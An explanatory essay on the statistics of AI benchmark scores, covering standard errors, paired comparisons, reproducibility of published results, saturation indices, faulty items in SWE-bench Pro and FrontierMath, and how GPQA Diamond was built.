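*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) reports both scores and answer lengths for many published models. Polaris-4B, which was trained from Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, scored 79.9% on AIME 2024 with reasoning on, compared with 72.4% for Qwen3-4B. But its median answer was also nearly twice as long, at 28,369 tokens compared with 14,750. Some or all of the 7.5-point gain may come from the extra text.

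DeepScaleR is a clearer case of improved efficiency. Its developers started from the smallest R1-Distill model, one of a family of small models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. Further reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME 2024 score by 7.4 points while its median answer shrank from 16,363 tokens to 9,780, so longer answers can't explain the gain.

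Comparing a trained model's pass@k with its starting model's pass@1 mostly measures the effect of the extra attempts. Tu and colleagues therefore ask for the same number of attempts for both models, and for a curve that shows how each model's accuracy grows with more attempts.

### Prompts, software and unanswered questions

Details that few readers check can change a score by several points. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested four R1-Distill models, changing one condition at a time and averaging 64 answers per question. Running the same test twice changed the scores by at most 1.4 points. On GPQA Diamond, reordering the options or moving the correct answer mostly changed the scores by more than 5 points. The models did best when the correct answer was always option A, which is how some public testing programs arrange the questions by default.

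AIME scores differed by up to 3.9 points between versions of the test that describe the diagrams differently. Moving the instructions from before the question to after it changed scores by less than 2 points, little more than scores vary when the same test is repeated.

A 5-point shift is about ten GPQA Diamond questions, or two-fifths of R1's gain over V3. The shift would largely cancel out if both models were tested with the options in the same order, so the baseline's test conditions matter as much as the new model's.

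*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects in nine small models. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. In a comparison of two testing programs, one model scored 26.6% with both, while another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Each of those scores averages only three runs on 30 questions, so the 4.5-point gap could be chance.

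A model can also raise its score by leaving fewer questions unanswered. If a model skips 10% of the questions on a four-option test, blind guessing on them would add 2.5 points. Tu and colleagues found that V3 left 480 questions unanswered on a test of factual questions, while R1 left 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions both attempted, at 34.6% against 27.5%, so its improvement didn't come only from answering more questions. On the same test, the R1-Distill counterpart of Qwen2.5-14B left 102 questions unanswered, compared with Qwen2.5-14B's 1,136, but it was less accurate on the questions both attempted, at 10.5% against 12.5%.

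### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on that endless supply. For a score $s$ on $n$ questions marked right or wrong, with one answer to each, it is:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

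For a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/198) = 0.031, or 3.1 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If testers repeated this with many sets of questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score.

| Test | Questions | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 75% | 3.1 points | 69–81% |
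| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 95% | 1.5 points | 92–98% |
| AIME, both papers of one year | 30 | 80% | 7.3 points | 66–94% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 90% | 1.3 points | 87–93% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 50% | 2.2 points | 46–54% |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the uncertainty from randomly sampled answers prediction noise and the uncertainty from the choice of questions data noise. With $K$ answers to each question, the standard error becomes:

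$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)}$$

Here $x$ is the model's chance of solving a given question. Sampling more answers per question shrinks only the second term. In an example from Miller, a model's chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the first term $1/12$ and the second $1/(6K)$. On a test of 198 questions, the standard error would be 3.6 points with one answer per question, 2.5 with four and 2.1 with 64. It would stay above 2.05 points no matter how many answers the tester sampled.

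Prediction noise is large on small tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each of their nine models 20 times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. A single model's scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024. They recommend at least ten runs on tests of that size.

Pass@k is even noisier. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) divided 128 answers per question from one model into 16 sets of eight and scored each set separately. On AIME 2024, pass@1 averaged 27.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, while pass@8 averaged 56.5% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports pass@8 scores of 53.3%, 56.7% and 66.7% on AIME 2026 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B under three seeds. The run with the highest pass@8 had the lowest pass@1.

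The difficulty of the questions also varies from year to year. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), most models do much worse on the AIME problems from 1994 and 2025 than on those from other years. The lower scores on the 2025 problems may be partly due to older problems having leaked into training data, but that hardly explains the lower scores on the 1994 problems.

The formulas above can also understate uncertainty because they assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about the same passage, and when Miller accounted for this in one such test, DROP, the standard error tripled. The formulas also leave out the uncertainty added by prompts and graders. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Solomon Messing showing that typical published standard errors are 40% to 60%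 too small. If that held for GPQA Diamond, the standard error at a score of 75% would be between 5 and 8 points rather than 3.1.

### Comparing two models question by question

A gain is the difference between two uncertain scores. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$$

On GPQA Diamond, the single-answer formula gives standard errors of 3.5 points for V3 and 3.2 for R1, which makes the standard error of their difference 4.7 points. The gain of 12.4 points is 2.6 times that standard error, but its 95% interval is wide, from 3 to 22 points.

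But V3 and R1 answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference on each question first. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results across questions, the standard error is:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

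With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of R1's gain falls from 4.7 to 3.4 points, and the interval narrows to 6–19 points. Averaging over 64 answers would narrow it further.

The same gain in total score can be strong or weak evidence of improvement, depending on which questions each model solved. Suppose a new model answers ten more GPQA Diamond questions correctly than an old one, a gain of about 5 points. If it solves ten that the old model missed and misses none that the old model solved, the gain is more than three times its standard error. If it solves 30 that the old model missed but misses 20 that the old model solved, the gain is only 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be luck.

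Wang shows that a tester can get more precision from the same questions by pairing two models' results on each question, averaging repeated answers, or doing both. On HumanEval, an older programming test with 164 problems, two models near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level if the tester compares only the totals from a single run. Either method alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to more than two models.

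Pairing requires results for individual questions, which a reader with two published totals doesn't have. Wang offers such readers a rule of thumb based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, with one answer per question, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of a single score. A reader can therefore calculate the single-score standard error, √(s(1−s)/n), and treat any gain of less than twice that value with suspicion.

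### Developers' scores against independent runs

Developers choose their own test conditions, so they could choose flattering ones. Epoch AI looked for signs of this on GPQA Diamond. It took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published score with its own standardised run:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
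| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −2.7 |

No difference is larger than one standard error, and R1's score was reproduced almost exactly. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. It also found no evidence that developers had inflated their scores with majority votes.

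The test is not very sensitive, though. A discrepancy had to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant, partly because the standard errors include variation from the choice of questions. That variation can't cause a difference here, since both sides used the same 198 questions. Mistral published no score of its own, so that row uses another evaluator's. Of the seven scores that developers published, six are higher than Epoch AI's. Averaged over all seven, the developers' scores are 1.1 points higher, which could be due to chance or slightly favourable settings. That difference is too small to matter for a gain like R1's, but it could change which of two models ranks higher when they are a point apart.

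### Published models under one protocol

The picture is worse for smaller models from academic and open-source projects, where the reported gains are often on AIME. Tu and colleagues re-ran such models with the same grader, the same family of prompts and the same number of samples. They averaged 32 answers per question and used three seeds. They ran the starting models in the same way, so it is possible to calculate how much of each gain remains on AIME 2024:

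| Model | Starting model, re-run | Published score | Score when re-run | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 (1.5B) | 31.2% | 46.7% | 30.9% | −0.2 |
| STILL-3 (1.5B) | 31.2% | 39.3% | 31.5% | +0.3 |
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | 31.2% | 43.1% | 38.5% | +7.4 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning v1 (1.5B) | 31.2% | 48.1% | 45.6% | +14.5 |
| Polaris-7B | 53.2% | 72.6% | 66.5% | +13.2 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 67.8% | 78.6% | 77.3% | +9.5 |
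| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 15.6% | 50.0% | 51.6% | +35.9 |

The gains of Open-RS3 and STILL-3 vanish, those of DeepScaleR and Polaris-7B shrink, and the other three stay about the same. Tu and colleagues attribute the discrepancies to differences in sampling, prompt templates, metrics and test versions. They caution that a gap between a published score and theirs shows how sensitive the result is to the procedure, and doesn't by itself show that the published score was wrong. Some scores also rose in the re-run. The Nemotron model's score on AMC 2023, another mathematics contest, went from a published 79.3% to 85.7%.

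DeepScaleR's remaining gain of 7.4 points is about two AIME questions, which would be weak evidence alone. But it also beat its starting model on the five other mathematics tests, by 3.8 to 8.1 points. Using their own setup, Hochlehnert and colleagues also found robust gains across benchmarks for DeepScaleR, but not for any of the other models trained by reinforcement learning from the smallest R1-Distill model. Open-RS3 again scored level with its starting model.

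"A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning" concludes that reinforcement learning brings only modest improvements, far below earlier claims. This applies mainly to small models already trained on R1's worked solutions. Gains were larger when developers started from a base model, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. One such run, Oat-Zero, raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4%, with a standard deviation of half a point or less. The version that Qwen's developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions still scored higher, at 82.9%.

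A gain can also look too large because the starting model's score is too low. In *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning. Most of the papers gave the starting models much lower scores than Qwen's official reports or standardised tests did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly tested starting model. The low starting scores came from problems such as unsuitable answer formats, graders that missed correct answers, and the wrong temperature. Fixing these problems would have produced the same improvement without any training.

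## Checking whether a benchmark can still separate models

On 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model from February, had the best score in Vals AI's GPQA Diamond table. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model as of June, scored 2.3 points lower. The top fifteen models came from seven developers and cost from $0.30 to $10 per million input tokens. All fifteen scored within 3 points of the top, about two standard errors for a score of 95% on 198 questions.

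The order also depends on who runs the test. Vals AI puts GPT-5.6 Sol 0.8 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a later model, puts Sol 0.7 points behind. Careful testing can't settle the order, because the test no longer has enough hard questions to separate the models.

### Saturation, stagnation and human performance

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if its top models score alike and close to the ceiling. If the models score alike but well below the ceiling, they call it stagnated. This may happen because the questions are too hard for all the models, the test is too noisy, or the questions have faults. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model arrives, and they give reasoning models as an example.

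The definition of saturation doesn't depend on human performance, because many benchmarks have no reliable human score and models that have all passed the human level can still differ from one another. Saturation can also be good news. If the questions are a fair sample of a task, scores near the ceiling may mean that models have mastered it.

### The saturation index

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best model and the $k$-th best with the noise in that gap:

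$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_k}{\mathrm{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_k(1-s_k)}{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}}$$

Here $s_1$ is the highest score and $s_k$ the $k$-th highest. When the two are equal, $S$ is 1, and as the gap grows, $S$ falls towards 0. Unusually, $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is by default the square root of the number of questions. Benchmarks in the study ranged from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions, and if the actual counts had been used, the largest benchmarks would have had tiny standard errors and hardly ever counted as saturated.

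Take Vals AI's top three scores on GPQA Diamond: 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The gap from first to third is 0.75 points. The square root of 198 is about 14, which gives a standard error of 8.2 points, an $R$ of 0.09 and an $S$ of 0.99. With the full 198 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points, $R$ is 0.34 and $S$ is 0.89. The study compares five models by default, so the fifth score, 93.94%, should really take the place of the third:

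| Models compared | Gap | $S$ with √198 | $S$ with 198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three | 0.75 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.89 (high) |
| Top five | 1.51 points | 0.97 (very high) | 0.64 (moderate) |

The study uses its own labels, calling saturation very high at 0.9 or above, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01, and very low below that. The same leaderboard can therefore count as very highly or moderately saturated, depending on a setting with no obviously correct value.

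The index also uses different thresholds from an ordinary significance test, where two models are usually distinguishable if the gap between their scores exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A gap of exactly that size gives an $S$ of only 0.02, which the study labels low saturation. Saturation is labeled "high" only when the gap is smaller than 0.6 standard errors.

Using the square root has the opposite effect because it enlarges the standard error. On GPQA Diamond, the factor is 3.75, so 0.6 enlarged standard errors equal about 2.2 ordinary ones, and the two lines nearly coincide. On a test with 10,000 questions, the factor is 10, so a benchmark of that size could count as highly saturated even though its top models were almost six ordinary standard errors apart.

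Akhtar and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. Replacing the square root with the full number of questions barely changed the ranking of benchmarks (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept their label. Comparing three models instead of five gave the same correlation, and 48% kept their label. The index is therefore better for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are than for deciding whether a particular benchmark is saturated.

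The formula also doesn't include the ceiling. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on 48 research-level mathematics problems, beating the runner-up by one problem. Both models failed on more than 40 problems, yet their index is 0.99, the same as for the top three on GPQA Diamond. Readers therefore need the scores as well as the index to tell a saturated benchmark from one that is still too hard.

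### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

The researchers collected benchmarks from 61 reports by large developers and from widely cited papers, and kept 60 text-only ones with a clear scoring procedure and usable leaderboards. Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high. The sample consists of popular benchmarks, so the share of saturated benchmarks overall could be quite different.

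When the researchers analysed all the properties together, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks were more saturated, while those with more questions were less so. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers $S$ for the same gap. Size still matters in practice because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

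Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age alone wasn't statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed benchmark, but they acknowledge that their data can't identify the cause. Older benchmarks may also be saturated more often simply because people wrote them to challenge weaker models.

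The study found no sign that keeping test questions private delays saturation, but only 4 of its 60 benchmarks were private. Across the whole sample, a benchmark had about a 52% chance of avoiding high saturation, so four picked at random would all avoid it about 7% of the time. Even if none of the private benchmarks had been highly saturated, comparing their saturation rate with that of the others would not have met the usual 5% threshold for significance. The study used a more sensitive method, comparing index values, but four values are too few to rule out a fairly large benefit. Its advice not to rely on secrecy alone is still reasonable, because models can improve enough to saturate a benchmark even if its questions never leak.

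Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than others of similar age. One example is ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which the study lists as unsaturated despite long exposure. The original version, ARC-AGI-1, has since become saturated, with five models scoring between 97.5% and 98.5% in OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra.

### A hidden ceiling

A benchmark's ceiling is often lower than 100% because some of its questions have wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording or faulty tests. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam both contain such errors. If correct answers are always marked wrong on a share $e$ of the questions, a perfect model scores only $1 - e$.

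Item errors shrink gains as well as scores. Suppose that 42% of a test's items are faulty in this way and that a new model raises the success rate on sound items from 60% to 80%. The reported score rises from 34.8% to 46.4%, so a 20-point gain looks like 11.6 points. As models improve further, their scores cluster just below 58%. To a reader who doesn't know about the errors, this looks like stagnation on very hard questions, when the models have solved nearly all the sound items.

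A 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro illustrates that faulty items don't always lower scores. In each of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, a model must add a feature to a real software project so that new tests pass and existing functions still work. OpenAI had found design faults and contamination in SWE-bench Verified and had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which seemed to leave almost 20 points of room for improvement.

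OpenAI then checked the tasks, as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the project code investigated each of these several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In parallel, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

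There were four main kinds of fault. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. Some instructions left out requirements that a model couldn't reasonably infer, and others pointed to the wrong behaviour. Some tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. This last kind raises scores, while the other three usually lower them.

With roughly 30% of the tasks broken, a model that solves tasks legitimately should have trouble scoring much above 70%, but the best score was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. By the agent-assisted count, only 531 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, the minimum is 105. Tests that check too little account for some of these passes, since the two reviews found about 30 and 69 such tasks. On the rest, the model may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code or known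 the project's original solution from its training data. Either way, a score above the share of sound tasks is a reason to distrust the benchmark.

The true share of broken tasks may exceed 30%, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that passed the filter. OpenAI's own models are also scored on this benchmark, so an outside audit would be useful.

### Errors in FrontierMath

A benchmark can contain errors even when experts write its problems. Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's original, mostly unpublished problems, and other mathematicians reviewed each one. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time, about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In a May 2026 notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, the share rose to 42%.

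The corrected version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June 2026. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Of the 338 that remain, 295 are in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 43 are in Tier 4, which covers research mathematics. The final error rate is about eight times the early estimate. Human reviewers apparently missed most of the faults. OpenAI similarly says of its own audit that better models have made such faults much easier to find.

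Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction while the ranking of models stayed similar, as one would expect if the faults hurt all models about equally. The old version was therefore mostly right about which model was ahead, but a reader who used it to judge how much mathematics was still beyond the models would have greatly overestimated the amount. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time, and models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. For some of the problems that seemed out of reach, the grader probably would not have accepted any correct answer. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3.

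Smaller repairs are also common. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems that had affected earlier scores. For one problem, only the grader was faulty, so Epoch AI could regrade the stored answers. Scores from before and after such a repair are not comparable.

### From 6% to 98% in fourteen months

Tier 4 shows how fast the room on a benchmark can disappear. In July 2025, the best model scored 6.3% and most leading models scored zero, according to Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. These were some of the leading scores along the way:

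| Model | Tier 4 score | Version |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | 6.3% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | Corrected |

The jump from 38% to 88% reflects both better models and a better test. Of the 50 original problems, 19 had errors. If those errors always led the grader to reject a correct answer, a perfect model would have scored about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached three-fifths of that.

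FrontierMath's developers expected the benchmark to saturate within a year or two when the record on Tiers 1–3 was still GPT-5.4 Pro's 50%, according to HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. A benchmark with a hidden ceiling will saturate sooner than such forecasts predict, because the models are closer to the highest achievable score than their results suggest.

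OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it, which could raise its models' scores. It had 28 of the 48 scored problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. On Tiers 1–3, however, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no sign that access explained the Tier 4 record at that point.

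Whether Tier 4 is saturated depends on the definition. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra saturates it. But the five models in OpenAI's table score 97.6%, 87.8%, 87.8%, 83.0% and 73.2%, which gives a low saturation index of 0.18. Tier 4 can still separate Astra from Claude Opus 5, which scores 73.2%, but it has almost no room to show that a later model is better than Astra.

It is also a small test. Two of the 43 problems are public, which leaves 41 for scoring, so each is worth 2.4 points. Astra's lead of nearly 10 points over Claude Fable 5.1 is therefore only four problems. Suppose Astra solved everything Fable 5.1 solved, plus four more. If the two models were equally good and four problems were each solved by only one of them, the same model would solve all four one time in eight. Each score is also the model's best at any level of reasoning effort, which tends to raise the scores slightly.

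Even so, Tier 4 separates some models that easier tests can't. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 both score 93.7% on GPQA Diamond in OpenAI's table, but they are 14.6 points apart on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) uses GPQA as its main example of a formula that no longer works: text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can do in a few hours.

### Five points at 50% and five points at 95%

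Even on a test with no faulty items, the meaning of a percentage-point gain depends on the starting score. On GPQA Diamond, going from 50% to 55% and going from 90% to 95% both require about ten more correct answers, but the first gain removes a tenth of the model's errors and the second removes half.

The same change can also be measured in the odds of a correct answer, which are the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones, $s/(1-s)$. The odds are 1 to 1 at a score of 50% and 19 to 1 at 95%.

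| Change in score | Reduction in errors | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 10% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 70% to 75% | 17% | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 90% to 95% | 50% | 9.0 | 19.0 | 2.1 |
| 94% to 99% | 83% | 15.7 | 99.0 | 6.3 |

From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, scores on MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified both rose by about 7 points. On MATH-500, where V3 already scored 90.2%, the gain removed 72% of the errors and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.9. On SWE-bench Verified, where V3 scored 42.0%, it removed 12% of the errors and multiplied the odds by 1.3. Measured by errors removed or by odds, R1 improved much more in competition mathematics than in repairing software.

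The best measure depends on the purpose. Points show how many more tasks a model will complete. The reduction in errors matters more to someone who has to find and fix every mistake. Odds are useful for comparing ability across tests of different difficulty, provided that ability and success are related roughly as the next section describes.

Near the ceiling, though, both error rates and odds can make very little evidence look impressive. A rise from 95% to 97% on GPQA Diamond multiplies the odds by 1.7, the same factor as R1's rise from 59.1% to 71.5%, but it represents only four more correct answers, compared with R1's 25. At that level, questions with wrong answer keys may account for most of the remaining errors, so two or three of them could completely change the comparison.

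Guessing similarly distorts the bottom of the scale. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice tests for its combined index so that random guessing scores zero. On that scale, the GPQA Diamond score rises from 45.5% for V3 to 62.0% for R1, a gain of 16.5 points instead of the 12.4 points between the raw scores.

### Scales that join several benchmarks

When models score near the maximum on a benchmark, researchers usually move to a harder one, and then they can no longer compare new models directly with old ones. A joined scale links the two benchmarks through models tested on both. If a model scores 90% on the old benchmark and 30% on the new one, the new one is harder, and with enough such results researchers can estimate how much harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced a method for this, and Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks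 at the time of Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The method comes from educational testing, where researchers have long compared students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as:

$$\mu_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ measures how quickly scores rise as capability increases. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, which justifies comparing odds. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the published scores. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

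ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35. A steep benchmark separates models of similar capability well, but only within a narrow range, and it saturates soon after models reach that range.

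The index also shows how much saturation shrinks the score gap between models. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had an index value of 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 162. The formula predicts ARC-AGI scores of 98.7% and 97.0% for those values, a gap of less than 2 percentage points. The actual scores on ARC-AGI-1 were 98.5% and 97.5%. For two models on either side of 145.4, the same four-point difference in the index would have produced a gap of 21 percentage points.

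Saturated benchmarks carry less weight in the capability estimate. Epoch AI assumes that the noise in a score has a standard deviation of $2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, where $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma_b$ is the noise at a score of 50%. The noise shrinks near the ceiling, but the curve relating capability to score flattens faster, so a score of 95% leaves 2.3 times as much uncertainty about capability as a score of 50%, and a score of 99% leaves five times as much. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling to enter the index. Joining benchmarks extends comparisons over time, but placing the newest models still requires some unsaturated tests.

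The most doubtful assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability, which Epoch AI concedes is over-simplified. The assumption has some support, since Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 even for benchmarks from different fields. But such correlations come partly from comparing weak models with strong ones, which almost any test ranks correctly. They are weaker evidence that one number can describe the differences between models that are close together at the top.

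The ranking of those models depends on the field. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts GPT-6 Astra first overall, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also set a record of 170 on a mathematics-only index, but Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164 on the software engineering index. This split is unlikely to be noise, because most generations of Claude models have done better in software and worse in mathematics than their overall scores would predict. A two-point overall lead could therefore depend largely on how many benchmarks of each kind the index includes.

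The formula also assumes that a capable enough model can reach 100% on every benchmark. If models level off at 58% because the remaining items are faulty, the fit will overestimate the benchmark's difficulty or underestimate its slope. Leaked test questions raise a model's score and hence its estimated capability. Developers reported some of the scores in the index's data themselves, so the earlier checks on how a score was produced still apply.

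Finally, it is unclear what an index point means outside the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes a close correlation with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. That correlation held until METR's measure also saturated. The distance between two index values also depends on the assumed curve, and a different curve could stretch one part of the scale and compress another. The index is good evidence about which of two models from different years is stronger, but weaker evidence that a ten-point gain this year represents as much progress as a ten-point gain two years ago.

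## Reading a gain on a science benchmark

GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam are the two best-known tests of scientific knowledge for AI models. How their organisers selected the questions affects what a score on either test means.

### How researchers built GPQA

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, each with four options. Two other specialists in the same field tried each question, as did three skilled people from other fields who could search the web. The writer could revise the question once, after the first specialist's attempt. In a post on an NYU site, David Rein, GPQA's lead author, puts the total cost at about $120,000. Specialists were paid almost $100 an hour on average, for roughly 30 minutes per question written and 15 minutes per question checked. The outsiders spent over 35 minutes per question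 on average, partly because correct answers earned them large bonuses.

For the Diamond subset, the researchers kept questions that both specialists answered correctly, or that one did while the other made a demonstrable mistake. They also required, as Vals AI notes, that at most one of the three outsiders answered correctly. This left 198 questions.

| Who answered | Which questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
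| Specialists in the field | All questions collected, before filtering | 65% |
| The same, not counting clear slips | All questions collected, before filtering | 74% |
| Skilled outsiders with web access | The broader set | 34% |
| Specialists in the field | Diamond only | 81.3% |
| Blind guessing | Any | 25% |

Artificial Analysis reports the 65% and 34% scores as results on the Diamond questions, but they come from the broader set. The outsiders couldn't have averaged 34% on Diamond, because it includes only questions that at most one in three of them answered correctly, which caps their average at 33.3%.

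The 81.3%, which comes from the benchmark catalogue LabIndex, is hard to interpret because the specialists' own answers determined which questions were included. At least one of the two specialists had to be right on every question, so their average couldn't fall below 50%. Suppose specialists had a 65% chance of getting each question right, and the researchers kept only the questions that both got right. Those two specialists would score 100% on the kept questions, but a new specialist would still score 65%. Real questions differ in difficulty, and the selection may have removed some of the hardest and most confusing ones from Diamond, so a new specialist would probably score between 65% and 81.3%.

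R1's 71.5% is therefore above one expert baseline and below another. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) uses a third, 70%, which R1 barely passes.

### From 39% to 96%

OpenAI's models show the whole course of the benchmark:

| Model | GPQA Diamond score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 39% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 50.3% | Vals AI |
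| o1 | 73.2% | Vals AI |
| o3 | 84.1% | Vals AI |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.7% | Vals AI |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |

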